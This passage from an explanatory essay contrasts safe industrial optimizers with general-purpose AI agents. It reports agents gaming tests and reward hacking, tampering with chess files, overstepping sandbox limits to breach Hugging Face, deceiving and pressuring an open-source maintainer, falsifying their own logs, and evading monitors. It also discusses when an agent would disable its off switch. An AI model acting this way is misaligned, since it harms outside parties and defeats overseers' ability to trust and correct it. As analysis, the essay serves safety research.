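The penalty is about 0.13 two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 two degrees above it. It starts before a breach and rises steadily after one, but it stays finite, so a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh it. On a small test installation with 22 servers, Zhan and colleagues multiplied the penalty's weight by five and then by ten. The controller stayed within the limit every time and used similar amounts of energy, so in that setting its behavior did not depend on a precise weight.

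Training also penalized the controller for departing from the actions in the records. This kept it close to the conventional controllers that had run the rooms for months, much as a penalty on KL divergence keeps a language model close to its starting point. The data center's operator also limited the system to four units in each room at first, while the conventional controllers ran the others. The operator allowed it to control six, and later all of them, once the earlier tests had gone well.

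The team measured how much energy the air-cooling units used as a percentage of the energy used by the servers:

| Units under learned control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All (11 in Room A, 10 in Room B) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Zhan and colleagues report improvements of 14% to 21% and more than 2,000 hours of operation without breaching the safety or operating limits. The percentages apply only to the air-cooling units, so the largest savings amounted to about 1% of the servers' energy use. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves a little wider, which could have shifted work to the chillers outside the room. To discourage this, the reward included a penalty for opening the valves. The team compared a period before the system took control of all the units with one after, and found that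 the water temperature and pump speed had hardly changed.

The comparison was less rigorous than BCOOLER's alternating days. Zhan and colleagues chose periods with similar server loads, but they compared tests from September to November with a baseline from May. Global Data Solutions, which employs some of the paper's authors, also paid for part of the work. Still, staying within the temperature limit was not guaranteed. On the test installation, where the team set a stricter limit, two rival learning methods saved energy but exceeded it.

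There is still little recent evidence from working plants. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a 2026 review, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. It also notes that simplified assumptions about server load inflate the savings estimated in simulations, and that learned controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed.

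### Why handing back control was safe

Human override helps only if people have time to use it and something better to switch to. In cooling they usually have both.

A large body of water and air warms slowly, and BCOOLER issued an order only every five minutes, so an operator could in principle read each one, notice a rising temperature and step in before the equipment overheated. By comparison, the plasma controller at TCV set its voltages 10,000 times a second. Automatic monitoring was still necessary because people don't watch every reading all night. Override is also poor protection against harm that builds up unnoticed, such as wear from switching a chiller on and off too often. Luo and colleagues guarded against this wear in advance by forbidding a chiller to switch more than once every two hours and by using hand-written rules, instead of the learned model, to decide how many chillers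 should run.

A competent conventional controller ran the plant unless an operator turned on AI control. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, and either DeepMind's team or Trane could switch BCOOLER off by hand. After that, Trane had to turn it back on manually. Some of these handovers alerted the team to faulty sensor data.

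Operators could switch BCOOLER off on a mere suspicion because they lost little by returning to the conventional controller. If BCOOLER saved 13% on average, an unnecessary day without it wasted roughly that day's saving, and the building stayed cool. A pilot whose automatic landing system fails close to the ground has no alternative with so little risk. A simple controller can also be the better choice when the optimizer's model is poor. Jadhav and Liu cite a 2014 result in which rule-based control outperformed model-predictive control once uncertainty exceeded about 67%.

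Rawat finds that companies in other industries that deploy reinforcement learning also usually give it a narrow part of a working system and keep the surrounding controller in place. Rawat concludes that the method suits problems where mistakes are limited and reversible, preferably with guardrails and a fallback. These deployments are partly a selected group, since companies are less likely to try the method where a mistake would be disastrous.

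### The off-switch game

Override also worked because the cooling programs had no way to resist it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, provide a simple model that makes this precise. A robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much the person would value a certain action. In the notation of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot has three possible moves:

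- **a:** take the action and bypass the person, for example by disabling the off switch.
- **s:** switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- **w(a):** propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Let U be the value of the action to the person. If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, the three moves have these expected values for the robot:

| Move | Expected value |
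|---|---|
| a | E[U] |
| s | 0 |
| w(a) | E[max(U, 0)] |

Waiting for the person is never worth less than the other two options, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Bypassing the person is worth 4 on average, and waiting is worth 7.

The robot's incentive to wait depends on the robot being uncertain about what the person wants and the person being reasonably rational. If the robot is sure the action is worth 10, waiting gains it nothing. If it is uncertain but the person makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 3 in the example, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

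BCOOLER needed neither assumption because it never had this choice. Its 12 settings were water temperatures, a flow rate, a pressure and the numbers of various machines to run. None of them could change the operators' switch, which belonged to the building's control system, so every order BCOOLER sent was a case of w(a), an action that people could block. BCOOLER did give up control when it found no permitted action, but it did so under a fixed rule rather than by comparing outcomes.

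BCOOLER also had no model of its operators. Its networks predicted energy use and 24 sensor readings, none of which represented what a person might do. Its uncertainty penalty concerned how the plant would behave, whereas the robot in the game is uncertain about what a person wants. The switch would have worked just as well if BCOOLER had been completely certain about its objective.

BCOOLER could still affect people's actions indirectly, since somebody might notice and turn it off if it let the water get too warm. In principle, a program could learn to avoid behavior that leads to a shutdown, including by hiding a problem. But BCOOLER scored each combination of settings on predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, so staying in control beyond that didn't improve the score.

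These protections depend on how engineers connect the program to the plant, and a few changes could remove them. If engineers let the program edit the building's control software, scored it on total savings over a year, and trained it to predict when operators would intervene, move a would become available and a shutdown would lower the program's expected score. Operators could then no longer rely on the switch to work, even with the same pumps and chillers.

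## General models inside an exact checking loop

BCOOLER could choose only 12 settings, but a language model can write almost any program or argument. Engineers can still close the system by controlling what happens to the model's output. The model proposes programs or proofs, a fixed checker scores them, and only results that pass leave the loop. The model can then be unreliable without doing much damage, provided the checker rejects bad results.

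### AlphaDev's sorting routines

DeepMind first tried a narrower version of this idea with AlphaDev, a relative of AlphaZero that searched for faster ways to sort short lists of numbers. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. According to Nature Asia, the researchers turned the problem into a game. Each move added one low-level instruction to a program, and AlphaDev scored well if the program sorted correctly and fast. Some of its routines are now in a standard C++ library.

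Short sorting routines are unusually easy to check. If a routine only compares and moves numbers, its behavior depends only on their initial order. Five numbers have 120 possible orders, or 541 if some may be equal, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Speed is harder to judge. Counting a program's instructions is quick, but the count is only a proxy for running time because some instructions take longer than others. Mankowitz and colleagues examine in their supplement how closely the two are correlated.

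### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses general-purpose language models and can rewrite programs hundreds of lines long. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but with no triangles and no loops of four links.

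The mathematician writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a candidate program, checks that the resulting network obeys both rules, and returns the number of links. They also supply a simple starting program and mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database to improve, plus a few others as inspiration.
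2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any advice from the user.
3. A language model proposes edits to the code. A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it, often starting with easy tests to eliminate bad candidates cheaply.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its score in the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

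The language model may give a mistaken reason for an edit, but this doesn't matter because only the score affects which programs survive.

In many of the mathematical experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a network or other object instead of building one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. According to Georgiev and colleagues, a single call to a language model can set off a search through millions of candidates. Counting calls therefore greatly understates the optimization pressure.

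Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly. The evaluator rounded each number in a candidate method to the nearest integer or half-integer before testing it, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass. Sims's swimming creatures, by contrast, had benefited from small arithmetic errors.

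### Results inside Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known practical result is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if it has processors to spare, so those processors are stranded. The rule gives each available machine a score, and Borg prefers the highest:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because the job would use half of each. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would use half the processors but only a tenth of the memory. The rule ranks the first machine higher because the job would keep its free processors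 and memory in balance.

AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator that used past records of jobs and machines. Google then tested the rule on recent records that AlphaEvolve had not seen and introduced it across all its data centers. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the introduction were in line with the simulator, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad version could have wasted capacity but not sent a job to an unsuitable machine. Google chose the rule over a reinforcement-learning system because it performed better and engineers could read it.

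Novikov and colleagues report three other results for Google's own systems:

| Task | Result | Protection against errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing up large matrix multiplications | 23% faster on average, cutting training time for Google's Gemini models by 1% | The program could change only how the work was divided, not the calculation |
| Simplifying a circuit in a TPU | Removed unnecessary bits | Verification tools and a review by the chip's designers |
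| Speeding up a core step in a language model | 32% faster | Random tests during the search, then experts confirmed that the code was correct for every input |

Conventional design software had also found the circuit improvement, so AlphaEvolve's contribution there was modest. Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists further uses, such as a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, but gives no details of how the company checked these results. All of the production figures come from Google.

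The successes also come from selected tasks. Novikov told VentureBeat that the team focuses on "problems with clear evaluators", and the white paper excludes tasks that need manual experiments. But more people are now writing evaluators, because Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an updated post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### Loopholes in the mathematicians' evaluators

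Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. Others checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

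f(x) = (x − 0.42)² − 0.0003

passes at every one of these points, with a value of 0.0001 at 0.4, but it is negative between about 0.403 and 0.437. A random function would rarely fail in such a narrow gap, but a search that gains from negative values will tend to find one. A finer grid only makes the gaps smaller. A complete repair uses a limit on how steep the function can be. If its slope never exceeds L and the points are a distance h apart, a value of at least Lh/2 at every point guarantees that the function is never negative in between. In this example the slope can reach 1.16, so each value would have to be at least 0.058, and the function would fail.

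The mathematicians found these loopholes in their own experiments, and their general remedy is to design evaluators more carefully. They say that preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints that their solutions had to satisfy. Both can be true, since someone may write a first evaluator quickly but need much longer to correct it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also relies on mathematicians to ensure that the score reflects the mathematics they intend.

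### Sakana AI's false speed-ups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. According to Import AI (2025), the company claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual versions in PyTorch, a standard tool for machine learning. The company's report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange), called the accompanying collection of kernels "verified".

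*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the speed-ups. In a February 22 post, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited the user main_horse with finding that the system had cheated. A flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

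Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick of this kind. The evaluator calculates the correct answer with a trusted program and leaves it in the computer's memory. The kernel being tested does nothing, but the evaluator reads its "output" from the same part of the memory, so it gets the correct answer and records an extremely short running time. Filling that memory with meaningless values before each kernel run would expose the trick.

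All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back* reports that Sakana strengthened its evaluation and planned to revise its claims. The Stanford lab whose test problems Sakana had used also made its tests more robust and published advice on judging whether a claimed speed is plausible. Hardware limits help with this. A kernel that has to move 4 gigabytes of data on a processor that can move 2,000 gigabytes per second needs at least 2 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong.

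The flaw resembles the one in GenProg, where a candidate program deleted the correct answers. In both cases, the candidates could access data that the evaluator relied on. The false speed-ups did little harm beyond embarrassing the company, but nobody caught them until after the company had announced them. Google's experts, by contrast, checked the final code for the language-model step before the result was announced.

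### What different checkers guarantee

These systems relied on several kinds of checker:

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof follows from the stated definitions and rules | The statement may not mean what people intended, or the checker may have a bug |
| Test suite | The program gave correct answers on the inputs tested | Other inputs may fail, or the program may interfere with the test |
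| Timing measurement | One run took a certain time on one machine | The program may have skipped the work, or be slower elsewhere |
| Human reader | Somebody who understood the purpose found no error | People miss things, especially in long arguments |

Random tests can miss a rare error. If a program fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Holding back some tests helps reveal programs that have adapted to the visible ones. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this method to thousands of attempts by agents to improve code, using a hidden set of realistic tasks.

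A formal proof can cover every input at once. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a program can check step by step. Georgiev and colleagues used it in their work on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They wanted the smallest possible sets in certain finite spaces, one for each prime number. AlphaEvolve's evaluator could test a construction on only a limited number of primes, so a high score did not prove that the construction worked for every prime.

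The available checks got weaker as the mathematics got harder. In three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, produced a formula for the size of a set and a proof. The mathematicians compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the data, so the mathematicians had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

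OpenAI's recent work shows a similar difference between proofs with and without Lean. In February 2026 the company released attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, this time with a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reports that the 249-page manuscript came with Lean files that never use "sorry", the word that marks a step without a proof. Anyone can therefore check the logic by running the files, without trusting OpenAI or its model.

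### Proving the wrong theorem

Even a flawless formal proof may prove something other than what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved it. Suppose somebody tries to state it formally like this:

*For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2.*

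This version omits the requirement that p and q be different. A proof can use any prime larger than N as both p and q, so the statement means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved over 2,000 years ago. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the conjecture would remain open.

A strong search makes such mistakes more dangerous. If the intended theorem is very hard and the flawed version is easy, a system that looks for any acceptable proof will probably prove the flawed version. The flawed statement is then the proxy objective, and the intended theorem is the true goal.

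People still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one, but this usually takes much less work than checking the whole proof. They also have to read the definitions, which can contain errors too. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* notes that people helped write OpenAI's Lean proofs and that experts outside the company still needed to check the translation from ordinary mathematics.

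The start-up Axiom publishes Lean proofs alongside versions that people can read, and Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that some have passed peer review. Lean is better at finding a gap in a long argument, while a specialist is more likely to notice that a theorem is suspiciously easy or says the wrong thing. It also helps if a person settles the formal statement before the search begins, because a system that can change the statement could pass by proving an easier one.

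## What general-purpose agents lack

When AlphaZero is losing a chess game, it can only choose another legal move, but a language-model agent with access to the computer running the game has more options. In a 2025 study, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research put such agents in a losing position against the chess program Stockfish. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), in a substantial fraction of trials, models including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek R1 edited the game's files rather than lose. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and usually learn to do so through reinforcement learning. Two models without this training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would fail.

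The agents could edit the board, which AlphaZero couldn't. Their incentive to win was no stronger, since AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game. If AlphaZero had been able to edit the board, self-play would have reinforced that too. But access alone doesn't explain the tampering, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the game alone until they were told that normal play wouldn't work.

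### Actions that nobody listed

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the chess experiment as a single toy setting and introduces eight others. In one, an agent records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones. In another, the agent has to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the agent has information showing that the checking program looks only for an answer in the right format. Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

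Two of the settings used multiple-choice questions, so a model could only pick an answer. Models still sometimes picked a wrong answer because, according to the prompt, the grader would reward it. A restricted action space therefore doesn't prevent gaming, but it limits the damage, as it did for the CoastRunners boat.

Whether agents lack this protection depends on how people deploy them. A chatbot without tools can only produce text. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can do far more than its designers could list, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in late July 2026. It was testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. To measure their full ability, it allowed them to use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122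 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About 92% of all runs had no such action, compared with 79% of Mythos 5's runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project, so they weren't independent failures. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

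Scientific American points out that no agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer on which it ran. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. It did not expect them to use it to approach people, and nobody had told them not to. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. That mistake is only part of the explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. AISI cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and it is still unsure how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

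### Limits made of instructions and software

BCOOLER's designers put hard constraints on its settings, and developers can do the same for some agent actions, for example by allowing connections only to a short list of websites. But many limits on agents are instructions, which work only if the model follows them.

The research organization METR tested this on o3 with a task about making a training program run faster. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how researchers added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026) reprints the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*:

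| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---:|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Ten percentage points is only two runs, so the differences between prompts may be due to chance. None of the instructions came close to stopping the behavior.

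A sandbox is a firmer limit, but it can fail if the software around it has flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found unknown flaws in a shared internal service and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

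"No internet access" is a limit on an outcome, much like BCOOLER's limits on future water temperatures. It would have held only if no program the agents could reach had an exploitable flaw. Krakovna and colleagues had imagined a traffic system that finds a security hole in real routing software, and the Hugging Face incident was close to that.

Optimization pressure made the limit harder to maintain. OpenAI had let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message exchange. Some tasks may also have been impossible, and an agent that keeps searching after it runs out of permitted approaches can only find forbidden ones. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

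### Simulators without the people

General-purpose agents have some simulators, since developers train and test them in artificial environments. One of OpenAI's training tasks, for instance, used a social media site that ran locally. But no simulator reproduces all the people and organizations that an agent can reach over the internet. AISI's simulated network was adequate for its challenge, but it did not include the maintainer of an open-source project.

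Good behavior in a simulator is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a plasma or balloon controller, because an agent may recognize that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned they might be in an evaluation extremely rarely, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. They cite work by Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse in staged scenarios when researchers suppressed its tendency to remark on being tested.

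In some deployments, agents work in a stationary environment. A programming task in a fresh sandbox is close to this, because the same command keeps giving the same result. The environment is no longer stationary when an agent's effects outlast its run. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The environment reacted much more strongly in the Hugging Face incident because it contained other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was building, over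 90% quickly joined. According to OpenAI, one agent stopped because it thought an action was unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Others refused to take part. Tests of single agents would have missed the influence agents had on each other.

The agents also adapted to fixes. OpenAI blocked the first message board in early July and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages in the same service. KataGo's defenses also failed against new attacks, but those attacks took researchers time to develop.

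### Checks that the agent tries to pass

People can check much of an agent's work before using it, as programmers can by testing and reading code. In the AISI incident, the maintainer's review kept the malicious code out of the project, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. Other actions, such as sending a deceptive message to a stranger, can take effect before anyone has a chance to review them.

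A different problem with automatic checks is that agents may work on the check instead of the task. METR found in 2025 that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, including every run of one task. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring program, although the tasks may also have been harder. The true rates could be higher than reported, because each of METR's two detection methods missed some hacks that the other caught.

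The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, but when METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched what the user intended, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and rewards high scores, and it knows of only one person who hacked a task the way the models do. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

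A year later, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements unusable. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

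| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with the wrong skill. METR concluded from other test results that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

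Other benchmarks have the same problem. Rogero describes an analysis in which the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to solve programming tasks. A second model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The code may have been good in those cases, but the pass rate no longer measured the model's ability to write it.

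Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already discovered a general way to produce the answers to their tasks. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed the scoring program would also examine how they had obtained each answer. This guess about the proxy was wrong. OpenAI's own version of the scoring program did not examine how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores.

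The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different copies of the records, but an independent test requires at least one copy that the agent can't change. BCOOLER's evaluation met this requirement because BCOOLER could not edit the thermometer readings that engineers used to judge it.

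### Human override and the choice to use it

People can stop an agent, and in both incidents they did. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of a security alert on July 28, although the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. OpenAI had more chances to intervene, as its own chronology shows:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
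- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was not required.
- **July 5:** After an outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed two days later.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 19 and 20:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, stop the tests and connect its agents to the break-in.

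Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent resisted being stopped, so the override was available throughout. People either did not understand what they were seeing or did not think it serious enough to use the override. Stopping a large test also wastes far more than switching off BCOOLER did, and the staff on call in June could not tell how far the activity would go.

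The override was also less secure than BCOOLER's, which the program could not reach. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of computers that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. METR separately investigated the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge, which people therefore couldn't override.

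Most agents also have no fallback controller, since no simpler program can take over an unfinished research task. The nearest equivalent is permission to give up. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried this in the setting with the empty file by telling models to skip any task they could not solve. The share of runs with invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7%. The instruction was less effective in programming tasks where one test required a wrong output. Across the three settings where they tried it, gaming fell greatly for the OpenAI and xAI models but changed little or rose slightly for the others.

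### Habits that spread beyond training

Unlike the simulated creatures, a language model can apply general lessons from one task to another, so exploits it learns in one task may appear in others.

Anthropic published evidence of this in November 2025. According to Rogero's summary, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found that learning to reward hack in training drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so anyone who tested the model only by chatting with it would have concluded that the problem was solved.

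One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens both the trick that earned the reward and a general tendency to disregard what people intended, which then shows up in unrelated tasks. A remedy called inoculation prompting fits this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions instead of defying them. Rogero reports that this worked better than training on human feedback, but that nobody understands well why it works and that later research found gaps in it.

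Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found weaker signs of carry-over in models that anyone can download. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which included mathematics and programming tasks in every case. Gaming rose by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. It rose by an average of 301% in the study's programming settings and by 43% in the other settings, such as sales and customer service. Part of the rise occurred because some of the earlier models struggled to make enough progress in the harder settings to game them at all. The comparison also cannot separate habits learned from successful hacks from the general effects of learning to reason at length.

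OpenAI's investigation connects training more directly to an incident. During training, one agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to it, copied it and received a positive reward. Such behavior became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. That model had also trained while the improvised message board existed. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the model's later behavior. This caution is appropriate because OpenAI has not trained a comparable model without those rewards.

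Fixing a flaw in a training task stops future models from learning to exploit it, but a model already trained on the flawed task keeps any habits it learned there.

### Measures that reduced the misconduct

Specific instructions can work much better than general ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting, and gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. In the sales setting, gaming fell almost to zero. But developers can't forbid an exploit by name until they know about it, so the effect is likely to be smaller in practice.

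OpenAI tested the safeguards that its commercial products include but the ExploitGym tests had lacked. With the standard product instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary, covers one kind of misconduct, and comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the incident. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so the next incident may be harder to catch.

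Monitoring works only while a model's behavior remains visible to the monitor. METR warns that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program and then fixing them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

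Most runs pass without any known incident. In its 2025 tests, METR detected no hacks in 99.3% of o3's HCAST runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and about 1,200 are known to have used the message board. Rogero cites a study of real programming sessions by the research group Transluce, which often found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. It rated nearly 2% of sessions as severe.

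Even when hacks are rare, the chance of at least one grows as people run more agents. If each run independently has a 0.7% chance of a hack, 100 runs have about a 50% chance of including at least one. The runs may also not be independent. At Hugging Face, one agent found working credentials that were soon available to hundreds of others.

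## Does success in closed worlds say anything about open ones?

Chip placement, balloon navigation and cooling control have good safety records. General-purpose agents lack most of the protections behind those records, so it isn't obvious that the records tell us anything about agents. An optimist might argue as follows:

1. Engineers have put strong optimizers of imperfect proxies to practical use.
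2. Those optimizers did little serious harm.
3. The reasons for this also hold for general-purpose agents, or engineers can make them hold.
4. Therefore, people can manage proxy optimization by general-purpose agents.

Two works come close to this argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people can control AI with the kinds of engineering and regulation they already use for other technologies. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2019) argues that optimizing a system hard for a bounded task can make it safer.

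### Few cases fit the first two premises

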